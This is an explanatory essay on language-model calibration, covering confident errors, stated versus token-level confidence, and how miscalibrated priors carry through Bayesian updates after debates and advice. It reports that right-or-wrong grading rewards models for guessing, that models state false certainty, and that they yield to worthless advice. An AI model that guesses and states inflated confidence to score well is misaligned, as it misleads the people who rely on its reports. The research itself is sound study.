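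Grading answers only as right or wrong discourages models from saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a guess then always has a better expected score than abstaining, even if its chance of being right is only 1 in 365. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. A developer who picks the version of a model that scores best on such tests will tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers according to a confidence threshold stated in the question.

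This is a good explanation of why models guess, but a weaker one of why they then report high confidence in the guess. A test that ignores the reported confidence gives no incentive to inflate it or to keep it accurate. Although post-training can make things worse, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it also reduces some false answers, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

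When a language model gets a question wrong that it answers correctly at other times, missing facts can't explain the error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind that the model made with high certainty. *HACK*, which shares several authors, repeated the search with more natural prompts.

1. Ask a model each question six times, five of them with some randomness in the output, and keep the questions that it gets right every time. These were about 66 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and about 31 percent in Natural Questions.
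2. Ask the same questions with a different introduction and keep the wrong answers.
3. Measure the model's certainty in each wrong answer and count those above a threshold.

The introductions were mostly harmless. In one used by Simhi and colleagues, a child asks for help with a school project. Another describes two students, contains deliberate spelling mistakes and mentions that half marks are enough to pass. *HACK* added everyday requests that human raters judged neutral. Even instructions to be accurate could lead to wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulous.

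Both studies measured certainty in three ways. The first was the probability of the answer's first token, and the second was the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's. The third was semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Low entropy means high certainty. For each measure, the certainty threshold was set to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it, using a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

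Simhi and colleagues found that between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were above the certainty threshold. In *HACK* the range was 9 to 43 percent. The models were open and had 7 to 27 billion parameters. The largest was no less certain in its errors than a smaller model of the same family.

These are shares of errors, and the errors were fairly rare. In *HACK*, changing the prompt led to wrong answers on 3 to 14 percent of the questions that a model had got right six times. With everyday prompts, Mistral-7B got about 9 percent of these questions wrong on Natural Questions, and about 40 percent of those errors were above the threshold for token probability, so confident errors were a little under 4 percent of all its answers. On TriviaQA they were just under 1 percent.

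The shares also don't establish overconfidence, since they leave out the correct answers that the models gave with the same certainty. The threshold for certainty could also be low. In one of the settings used by Simhi and colleagues, it was 0.5 for Mistral's token probability, so an answer at 55 percent counted as certain. Adding the correct answers from these experiments would make the models look better than they are, because the experiments kept only questions the models had already answered correctly, which is not an admissible selection in Dawid's sense. The shares do show that certainty separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, so anyone who trusts every answer above these thresholds will accept some of the errors.

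Simhi and colleagues also compared base models with versions that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. About 20 percent of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 percent of the tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. The researchers conclude that tuned models are less calibrated. Wrong answers alone can't prove that, but the shift is in the direction we would expect from the GPT-4 plots and from right-or-wrong rewards.

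Confident errors recurred across different introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27 percent (questions in both sets as a share of questions in either), compared with under 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. Rewording a question therefore does not reliably expose a confident error.

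Getting a question right six times may be weak evidence that the model knows the answer. In *Illusions of Confidence* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but adding misleading context cut its accuracy on them from 100 to 33.8 percent. *HACK* has some evidence that the right answer was still stored in the model. Adjusting the model's internal activations towards those seen with correct answers fixed 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 percent on questions the model had never got right.

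### How the question about confidence is asked

Token probabilities are one prior signal. Another is self-reported confidence, which depends heavily on how one asks for it. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this in August 2026 with short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one, but if it rules out only the white box, the pencil's location can't be determined. The test used 150 stories with a determinable answer and 300 without one, and the model, Qwen3-4B, could express uncertainty in three formats.

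| Format | Uncertain response | False certainty in the 300 open stories |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | "might" or "could" rather than "is" | 14% |
| Abstaining | "I don't know" | 27% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Anything below 5 | 80% |

The stories determine what can be known, so this test doesn't select cases by whether the model turned out to be right. The results are direct evidence of overconfidence, at least in the first two formats. The scores are harder to interpret because the model had to write them without first giving an answer. A 5 could also mean that the model was sure the story left the matter open.

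Mazzaccara and colleagues also searched the model for the features (patterns of internal activity) that produce uncertain language. Certainty seemed to be the default, and a small group of features had to override it to produce a word such as "might". Strengthening 20 of those features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentence format and 30 of 82 in the abstention format, but only 1 of 241 in the score format. In the score-format errors, the probability of a 5 was already about 95 percent, and strengthening the features barely changed it.

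This result comes from one small model, tested on logic rather than recall and without step-by-step reasoning. Mazzaccara and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduced overconfidence. But other small models have the same trouble stating their confidence as a number. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Reported confidence that hardly varies is nearly useless for setting a prior, because the calibrated prior for almost every answer is then close to the base rate.

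### Stated confidence or token probabilities?

Measurements from 2026 don't show that either stated confidence or token probabilities are always better calibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two signals in seven models on a multiple-choice test in English and in African languages. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, both very large errors. In English, the two signals were about equally well calibrated. Token probabilities ranked the answers better in both English and the African languages. On a second test, the difference in calibration was small even in the African languages.

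Both training and language affect a model's confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning are poor at stating their confidence, and that their token probabilities are usually a better signal. Some earlier work on post-trained models found the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews the conflicting studies and reports that which signal is better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are the same. A result for one prompt and scoring method is therefore a poor guide to results for another.

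A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities also carry partly different information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a Gemma model chose from a set of confidence levels, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, far better than a stated confidence that is nearly always at its maximum. The model's internal activity just after its answer also predicted part of the stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't account for. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on the other.

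Calibration can also change with the questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples several answers to each question, takes the most common one and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. Before any correction, the expected calibration error of this average was about 0.18 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. Someone who assumed the first set's error for the second would have set many priors much too high or too low.

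### Guessing rates

The most widely reported figures on made-up answers measure how often models answer wrongly when they could have declined, rather than how confident they are. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, allows models to decline to answer and deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without such a penalty give models an incentive to guess. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

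The rates can differ a lot between leading models. In late 2025, the firm measured 88 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A high guessing rate is not a calibration error, because the rate is calculated without the model's confidence or its correct answers. Suppose two models with guessing rates of 88 and 48 percent each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly (an invented number). On the other 400 questions, the first gives 352 wrong answers and declines 48 times, while the second gives 192 wrong answers and declines 208 times. So 63 percent of the first model's answers are correct, compared with 76 percent of the second's. The first model is calibrated if it reports 63 percent confidence in every answer, while the second is underconfident by 16 points if it reports 60 percent, even though it guesses much less often.

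The guessing rate affects the base rate of correct answers among those a model gives. Before considering the model's confidence, the odds that an answer is correct are about 1.7 to 1 for the first model and 3.1 to 1 for the second.

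## What happens to an error in the prior when evidence is added?

When an overconfident model's stated confidence is used as the prior in Bayes' rule, the posterior after the debate has exactly the same error on the log-odds scale. Enough evidence about the answer can outweigh that error but cannot correct it.

### The error identity

Write s for the stated confidence and c for the calibrated prior. Let L be the actual likelihood ratio of the debate outcome and M the ratio that someone uses in the calculation. Then

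computed posterior log-odds = log-odds of s + log M

correct posterior log-odds = log-odds of c + log L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

error in the posterior = (log-odds of s − log-odds of c) + (log M − log L)

The first bracket is the calibration error of the prior, and the second is the error in the likelihood ratio. L must be the likelihood ratio among answers with stated confidence s, because a confident model may respond to challenges differently from an unsure one.

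The debate outcome appears only in the second bracket, so the first bracket is the same whether the model keeps its answer or changes it. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95 percent on answers that are right 60 percent of the time, and that, as in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio is 4/3 if the model keeps its answer and 0.5 if it changes it.

| | Computed from 95% | Correct, from 60% | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
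|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 95.0% | 60.0% | 35.0 | 2.54 |
| Model keeps its answer | 96.2% | 66.7% | 29.5 | 2.54 |
| Model changes its answer | 90.5% | 42.9% | 47.6 | 2.54 |

If the model changes its answer, the original answer is more likely wrong than right. The calculation still gives the original answer a 90.5 percent probability of being right, even though every step after the prior was correct.

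An error in the likelihood ratio can add to the error in the prior. Someone who took survival for strong evidence and used a ratio of 4 would get 98.7 percent, a total error of 3.64 in log-odds. The two errors could also cancel, but only if the ratio for survival were about 0.105, which would treat survival as strong evidence against the answer.

Calibration errors nearly as large as the one in the invented example occur in real models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model stated about 98 percent confidence on average but was right about 82 percent of the time, a gap of 2.38 in log-odds. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was not buried in other material. If the OpenAI model changed an answer when challenged, and that change had a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the computed probability that the original answer was right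 would be 96.1 percent, when it should be 69.5 percent. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because a provisional regrading reduced the number of wrong answers.

Small models can be much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's device. Its stated confidence on factual questions was almost always near 99 percent, but 67.9 percent of its answers were both confident and wrong, so at most 32.1 percent were right. That is a log-odds error of at least 5.16. If each survived challenge has a likelihood ratio of 4/3, a typical answer would have to survive at least 18 independent challenges before the model's initial confidence was justified.

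### Why the update itself can look wrong

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) splits the error of a confidence in a related way, but on the probability scale. One part of the mean squared error comes from the average confidence on a problem, and the other from how far the confidence moves when the evidence changes.

The error for the 95 percent answer is 35.0 points before a retention and 29.5 points after it. More than 99 percent of the mean squared error comes from the level. The small remainder arises because the computed probability rises by only 1.2 points when it should rise by 6.7. The calculation gives the debate exactly the right weight, although the small rise might suggest too little. The probability barely moves because it started so close to 100 percent.

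Checking the update for coherence doesn't reveal the error either. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if a claim is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. It then compares that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other three numbers. A model that answered 95, 80, 60 and 96.2 percent, in that order, would pass. Because the test doesn't use known correct answers, it is useful for moral questions and other matters of judgement, but it can't detect a bad prior.

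When Atwell and colleagues correct a prior, they also correct the posterior by scaling its odds. In the example, the correction reduces the prior odds from 19 to 1.5, and reducing the posterior odds of 25.3 by the same factor gives 2, the correct posterior odds. If they corrected only the prior, it would fall to 60 percent while the posterior stayed at 96.2 percent, as if one retention had a likelihood ratio of about 17.

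### Do priors wash out?

The standard Bayesian reply to worries about priors is that enough evidence makes the prior irrelevant. The table shows what happens if the answer in the example survives a series of independent challenges.

| Retentions | Computed | Correct | Gap in points | Actual errors per expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 60.0% | 35.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 29.5 | 8.8 |
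| 3 | 97.8% | 78.0% | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| 9 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 99.98% | 99.79% | 0.2 | 12.6 |

The model must keep its answer through nine challenges before the correct confidence reaches about 95 percent, where the stated confidence began. It would keep even a correct answer through nine such challenges in a row only 13 percent of the time.

Whether the prior washes out in this table depends on the scale. The gap in percentage points almost disappears, but the gap in log-odds stays at 2.54. Pruss (2012), in *Priors don't wash out*, argues that log-odds is the right scale. He imagines two people, Sam and Jennifer, who start out 10 and 90 percent confident in a claim and see the same evidence. When Sam reaches 99.9 percent, Jennifer is at 99.9988 percent, so the probability Sam assigns to the claim being false is still 81 times hers. A commenter replied that the difference between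 their probabilities does go to zero, which is a legitimate sense of washing out.

Both are right, and which scale matters depends on the use. For a single unimportant answer, the difference between 99.6 and 95.2 percent hardly matters. But someone who relied on 1,000 answers with nine retentions each would expect about 4 errors and get about 48.

The mathematical results behind the standard reply concern the difference in probabilities. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, illustrates them with two investigators who draw balls from an urn with replacement to find out how many of its ten balls are black. One expects mostly white balls and the other mostly black. As the draws accumulate, both become nearly certain of the true number, so they come to agree. Leonard Savage proved a result of this kind in 1954.

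Such theorems concern the limit of infinite evidence. After any finite amount of evidence, as Titelbaum notes, some prior leads to any given posterior short of certainty, unless the evidence settles the matter outright. More general versions of the theorems also give a weaker guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they show only that the two people must be certain they will agree in the long run. Dawid's forecaster had the same kind of assurance about his own calibration.

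For debates, we can work out roughly how long the long run is. Suppose the original answer faces a series of independent challenges, each starting afresh. If the answer is correct, the average change in log-odds per challenge is

0.8 × 0.288 + 0.2 × (−0.693) = 0.092

If the answer is wrong, it is

0.6 × 0.288 + 0.4 × (−0.693) = −0.105

A wrong answer that starts at 95 percent confidence therefore needs about 28 challenges, on average, to fall to 50 percent, compared with about four if it started at the calibrated 60 percent. The arithmetic debates of Du and colleagues had two rounds.

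### When even endless evidence is not enough

**Bayes' rule cannot correct a prior of exactly 0 or 1.** The odds are then zero or infinite, and multiplying them by any finite likelihood ratio above zero leaves them unchanged. Most of the 40 stock predictions made with complete certainty were wrong, but Bayes' rule would have kept them all at 100 percent after any evidence short of an outright refutation.

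Language models sometimes report 100 percent confidence, so anyone who uses these reports has to cap them before updating. The choice of cap is then part of the prior. With a cap of 99 percent, seven independent changes of answer, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, bring the computed probability below one half. With a cap of 99.9 percent, it takes ten.

**An error in the prior may also persist if the likelihood ratio isn't known exactly.** Suppose that correct answers survive 80 percent of challenges and wrong ones usually survive 60 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that, on this question, the model would defend a wrong answer just as well as a correct one. If the answer then survives 80 percent of a very long series of challenges, that result rules out the usual kind of wrong answer but leaves open the possibility of a well-defended one.

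All of that evidence together has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10. It raises the prior of 95 percent to 99.5 percent and the prior of 60 percent to 93.8 percent. More challenges can't bring the two figures closer together.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that even tiny uncertainty about how often each signal occurs in each state of the world can lead to lasting disagreement. The usual model assumes that two people know these frequencies. For every such model, they construct a form of vanishingly small doubt under which each person is nearly certain that he will learn the truth and that the two will end up with substantially different beliefs. Other forms of doubt do not have this effect, so the result shows only that lasting disagreement is possible.

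Acemoglu and colleagues also give an example of evidence that becomes less convincing when there is too much of it. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country may look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site suggests that the measurements are wrong. Similarly, if a model kept its answer against 2,000 challengers, we would wonder whether it ever changes an answer.

**An error in the prior can fade if the thing being estimated may change.** *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) estimates, while a model is still reasoning, whether it will reach a correct answer. The method adds a log likelihood ratio for each new stretch of text, but first allows for some chance that the reasoning has moved between a reliable and an unreliable state. If that chance were 10 percent in either direction, a prior of 95 percent would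 fall to 86 percent and one of 60 percent to 58 percent before any new evidence, and the log-odds gap between them would shrink from 2.54 to 1.49. This makes sense for reasoning that can go wrong or recover, but the correctness of a fixed answer to a factual question doesn't change during a debate.

**Results from other questions do correct the prior.** If someone checks the model's answers against a key, the results are evidence about c itself, which a debate about a single answer doesn't provide. Dawid describes a forecaster who starts with no idea how often an event occurs and, after seeing it r times in n trials, gives it a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 600 correct answers out of 1,000, this forecaster would give the next answer a 60 percent chance of being correct.

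### What holds whatever the prior

Some conclusions don't depend on the prior. Evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the answer from any prior other than 0 or 1, and evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers it. The strength of the evidence, as measured by the ratio, is also the same for everyone who accepts the two survival rates, though the change in percentage points depends on the prior.

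The statistician Richard Royall distinguished between what a result is evidence for, what one should believe after seeing it, and what one should do. *Statistics, Foundations of* illustrates the distinction with a medical test that is positive for 95 percent of infected people and 2 percent of uninfected people. A positive result is strong evidence of infection, with a likelihood ratio of 47.5. But if only one person in 1,000 is infected (an invented figure), someone who tests positive has a 4.5 percent probability of infection. Whether to treat that person also depends on the consequences of treating or not treating them.

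The same is true of a debate. We can calculate from the survival rates that a retention multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 4/3, but we also need a prior to conclude that the answer is probably correct.

### Break-even priors and prior ranges

If nobody trusts the prior, one can run the calculation backwards and ask what prior would be needed. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this idea to a 1950 book by I. J. Good. The formula is

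required prior odds = target posterior odds / likelihood ratio

Good's example was extrasensory perception. If someone correctly guesses three random digits in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of a perfect psychic is 1,000. Anyone who started with odds of psychic ability below 1 to 1,000 should still think luck is the more likely explanation.

A target posterior of 90 percent corresponds to odds of 9. To reach it after one retention, the prior odds must be 9/(4/3), or 6.75, which is a probability of 87.1 percent. This break-even prior is 83.5 percent after two independent retentions and 94.7 percent after a change of answer.

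The break-even prior is useful in practice because one only has to determine whether the calibrated prior is above 87.1 percent, not its exact value. A modest sample of checked answers may be enough for that. Held and colleagues mention the objection that working backwards lets people choose a prior to get the posterior they want. That would be a misuse here, since one has to compare the required prior with the model's actual record. The stated prior of 95 percent is comfortably above the threshold, but the calibrated prior of 60 percent is far below it.

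Another option is to carry a range of priors through the calculation. Suppose we know only that the calibrated prior lies between 20 and 95 percent. After a single retention with a ratio of 4/3, the posterior lies between 25 and 96 percent. That range is almost as wide, so the retention is too weak to make up for a poorly known prior. Evidence with a ratio of 100 would narrow the range to between 96.2 and 99.95 percent, and most people could then ignore the uncertainty about the prior. Calculating the range is therefore a quick way to check whether a debate outcome is strong enough.

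### When rankings survive

Many systems need probabilities only to rank answers, either to pick the best one or to find the least reliable ones for a person to check. A miscalibrated prior does less harm in these systems, as long as it doesn't change the ranking.

Among answers with the same debate outcome, a miscalibrated prior gives the same final ranking as a calibrated one if higher stated confidence always goes with a higher calibrated prior and the likelihood ratio is the same for all of them. The update then adds the same amount to every answer's log-odds. The ranking also stays the same across different outcomes if the prior is off by the same amount in log-odds for every answer.

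When two answers have different debate outcomes, updating can rank them in the wrong order even if their stated confidences ranked them correctly before the debate. For example, the earlier model might give one answer with 90 percent confidence and another with 70 percent, when its answers at those levels are correct 70 percent and 55 percent of the time.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 70% |
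| Calibrated prior | 70% | 55% |
| Debate outcome | Changed (ratio 0.5) | Kept (ratio 4/3) |
| Computed posterior | 81.8% | 75.7% |
| Correct posterior | 53.8% | 62.0% |

The computed posteriors favour A, but B is more likely to be correct. The debate outcomes favour B by 0.98 in log-odds, which is enough to overcome A's real prior lead of 0.65 but not its stated lead of 1.35. Overconfidence that exaggerates the differences between answers therefore gives the debate too little weight in the ranking.

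If the stated confidence is nearly constant, it has little effect on how the answers are ranked. The on-device model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance. If all its answers had the same prior, the debate outcomes alone would determine their ranking. With survival rates of 80 percent for correct answers and 60 percent for incorrect ones, that ranking would have an AUROC of 0.60, which is weak but better than the model's own confidence. The posteriors would still be far too high if the shared prior were 99 percent.

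Song and colleagues found that better probabilities and better rankings often don't go together. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the version of their tracker that used only numerical scores had a Brier score 0.182 better than a moving average of those scores, but its AUROC was 0.107 lower than the best simple method's. On the hardest problems of another mathematics test, adding up evidence from the text, such as signs that the model was correcting itself, raised AUROC by 0.110 over the best simple method, while the scores alone raised it by only 0.017.

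### What the error costs

The damage from a wrong posterior depends on the decision that someone bases on it. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests makes this easy to calculate. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

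p − 9 × (1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero exactly when p is above 90 percent.

Suppose someone applies the rule to an answer that the model stated with 95 percent confidence and kept after a challenge. The computed posterior of 96.2 percent implies an expected score of 0.62 points, so they give the answer. But the answer's actual probability of being correct is 66.7 percent, which makes the expected score −2.33, compared with zero for saying "I don't know."

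If the model changes its answer, the computed posterior for the original one is 90.5 percent, still just above the threshold. Someone who followed the rule would therefore submit the original answer, with an expected score of −4.71. Over 1,000 questions, they would submit all 1,000 original answers and score −3 points per question, the same as if there had been no debate. With the calibrated prior, they would submit none of them and score zero.

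The same error lowers the score far less at a threshold of 50 percent, where a wrong answer loses 1 point. Someone with the correct posteriors would give the 720 answers that survived and decline the other 280, for an average of 0.24 points per question. Someone who started from 95 percent would again give all 1,000 and average 0.20. The same 2.54 error in log-odds therefore lowers the average by 0.04 points per question, compared with 3 points at the higher threshold.

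## Do language models follow Bayes' rule when they are challenged?

The survival rates in the examples so far are invented. Real rates depend on how a model revises its confidence when another model disagrees with it. A model that followed Bayes' rule would give up an answer only when the disagreement outweighed its confidence. In experiments, models depart from the rule, sometimes yielding to worthless advice and sometimes becoming more confident for no good reason.

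### Advice from a model that did not exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then told each model that another language model had answered the same question, and gave this adviser's accuracy on such questions, which ranged from 50 to 100 percent. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

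They also varied whether the model could see its original answer when it made its final choice. In half of the trials, "xx" replaced that answer. This can't be done with people, who remember what they said, but a language model has access to its earlier answer only if the answer is in its input. The researchers could therefore record the model's original confidence and then have it choose again without seeing its first answer.

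They compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, which applies Bayes' rule to the model's original confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7, so the model's confidence should fall to 63 percent. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 90 percent.

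This calculation uses a corrected prior. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 75.6 percent of 40,000 questions correctly, but its token probabilities were overconfident. The researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, dividing the model's log-odds by 3.3, which left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09.

When the original answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. In the example, a drop 2.58 times the ideal observer's would take the model from 80 to 37 percent, and it would switch answers.

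The points at which the model switched answers show the same overreaction. With two options, Bayes' rule favours switching exactly when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes' rule) | Confidence at which the model switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
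| 70% | 70% | 96% |

If an adviser is right half the time on a two-way question, its advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the model's confidence. The prompt included a note that 50 percent was random chance. Yet the model usually switched answers if its confidence was below 77 percent. Distrust of its own prior can't explain this, because a discounted prior would still favour the original answer if the advice added nothing. The model must have treated the disagreement itself as evidence.

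### Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its original answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 percent. When the original answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed its own. In those trials, its confidence averaged 21 points above the ideal observer's, although it had learned nothing new. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias.

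The model wasn't just copying the answer it saw. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when it saw its real answer. In another version of the latitude test, they told the model that the original answer came from a different language model. The bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2 percent of trials when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden.

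In a debate, a model normally sees its earlier answer, so the choice-supportive bias and the overreaction to disagreement act in opposite directions. Which is stronger depends on the model. After opposing advice with the original answer in view, final confidence was 9 points above the ideal observer's for Gemma 3 12B, 1 point above for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 25 points below for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which switched answers in 83.8 percent of these trials. A correction fitted to how one model retains its answers could therefore make another model's updating worse.

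These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the adviser only named an option, whereas a challenger in a debate gives reasons. The ideal observer also assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, though the prompt described the two as trained on exactly the same data. If they tended to make the same errors, agreement should raise the model's confidence by less than the ideal observer assumes, and the model's response to supporting advice would be further from ideal than the figure of 1.10 implies.

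### How much weight the prior gets

A model can overreact to a message by giving the message too much weight or its own prior too little. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, estimate the weight on the prior separately. Their "evidence-integration law" is about a margin, the logarithm of how many times more probable the model finds a proposed answer than the correct one:

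final margin = w × prior margin + push from the message

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. The likelihood ratio is added to the prior log-odds, which otherwise stay as they were.

Kawada and Kellis measured w using arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15. They recorded the probabilities a model assigned to various wrong answers before any of them appeared in the prompt. They then presented each wrong answer as a tool's output or a user's statement and recorded the probabilities again. The slope of the final margin against the prior margin is w. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested on arithmetic, and between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 combinations of model and subject outside arithmetic.

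Suppose a model assigns 127 about 55 times the probability of 137, a log-odds margin of −4. A weight of 0.4 shrinks the margin to −1.6, so 127 is only about five times as probable before the message is taken into account. To make 137 more probable than 127, the message then has to multiply the odds by more than about five, whereas under Bayes' rule it would have to multiply them by more than about 55.

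Despite its low weight, the prior strongly affects which errors a model accepts. For each problem, Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer that the model gave most often on its own. When they proposed that answer, the models adopted it 65 to 99 percent of the time. Gemma-4-31B, the most resistant, adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65.4 percent of trials, but adopted other wrong answers about as far from the truth in only 6.4 percent.

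This happens mostly because the model already leaned toward the error. On 77 to 96 percent of the problems with a typical error, depending on the model, the error had a higher prior probability than the correct answer, so the message only had to confirm it. Under Bayes' rule, a claim that starts out likely also needs less evidence, so this part of the result is consistent with the rule. The models adopted their typical errors somewhat more often than the measured prior predicts, but noise in that measure may explain some of the excess.

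This could do a lot of harm in a debate between copies of one model. Suppose a challenger is wrong on 20 percent of questions. At the rates for Gemma-4-31B, the model would adopt a wrong answer on about 1 percent of all questions if the challenger's errors were unlike its own, and on about 13 percent if they were errors the model itself typically makes.

The order of messages also matters. For a Bayesian, the order of conditionally independent messages makes no difference. But if a model gives its current margin a weight of 0.4 at each message, the original margin has a weight of 0.16 after two messages and 0.064 after three. On arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis confirmed that later messages counted for more and that a second message added less than the first when the two agreed. The models largely ignored exact repeats, as they should.

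Models also failed to use evidence they could work out for themselves. In one task, the researchers gave them a set of logical constraints and a proposed solution that violated at least one. Qwen3-32B rejected every such solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the problem and given the same solutions. All twelve models adopted invalid solutions at least 93 percent of the time.

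### Is one the right weight?

A weight below one is a mistake only if the prior deserves full weight. Kawada and Kellis use raw token probabilities as the prior, and these may be overconfident. If so, the prior needs to shrink, and temperature scaling does exactly that. With z for the raw log-odds and T for the temperature,

correct posterior log-odds = (1/T) × z + log likelihood ratio

The correct weight on the raw prior is therefore 1/T. Kumaran and colleagues fitted temperatures of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, 2.5 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.5 for GPT-4o, which give weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.29. All three are within the range of 0.20 to 0.65 that looks irrational if the correct weight is assumed to be one.

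Take a model whose raw confidence is 96.4 percent, and suppose an adviser with 80 percent accuracy disagrees on a two-way question.

| Weight on the raw log-odds | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 87.1% |
| 0.30 | 73.1% | 40.5% |

If the temperature of 3.3 is right for this kind of answer, the model should switch. A model that gave its raw prior full weight would keep an answer that is probably wrong.

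The benchmark slope of one also depends on how the source makes mistakes. If a source tends to err towards answers that the model itself rates as plausible, as another copy of the same model does, then a plausible answer is weaker evidence than an odd one, because the source would often give the plausible answer even when it was wrong. A perfectly Bayesian model that accounted for this would show a slope below one in the arithmetic test.

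So the discount may be a correction, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is only that. The similar numbers come from different models and different tasks, two-way questions about latitude in one case and open arithmetic in the other. More importantly, the weight on the prior depends on the source of the message. In all nine models, it was lower for a tool's output (0.00 to 0.44) than for a user's statement (0.30 to 0.85). The prior is equally overconfident in both cases, so correcting it can't require two different weights. The source's mistakes don't explain the difference either, since a calculator is less likely than a person to share the model's errors. Gemma-4-E4B's weight was 0.60 with a user and 0.00 with a tool, and a weight of 0.00 would be right only if the prior carried no information about which answer was correct.

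The correct weight on the prior also depends on how one reads the final probability. If the final probability is taken at face value, the correct weight is 1/T. If the final log-odds are inflated by the same factor as the prior log-odds, the correct weight is one, and the evidence has to be inflated by that factor too. Gemma 3 12B may work this way. Kumaran and colleagues divided both its original and its final log-odds by 3.3. When the model got no advice and couldn't see its answer, the two confidences differed by only 0.1 points on average, so there was no sign that it had corrected its own overconfidence in between. But errors in opposite directions could have cancelled in that average, and a model might discount its prior only when it has advice to follow.

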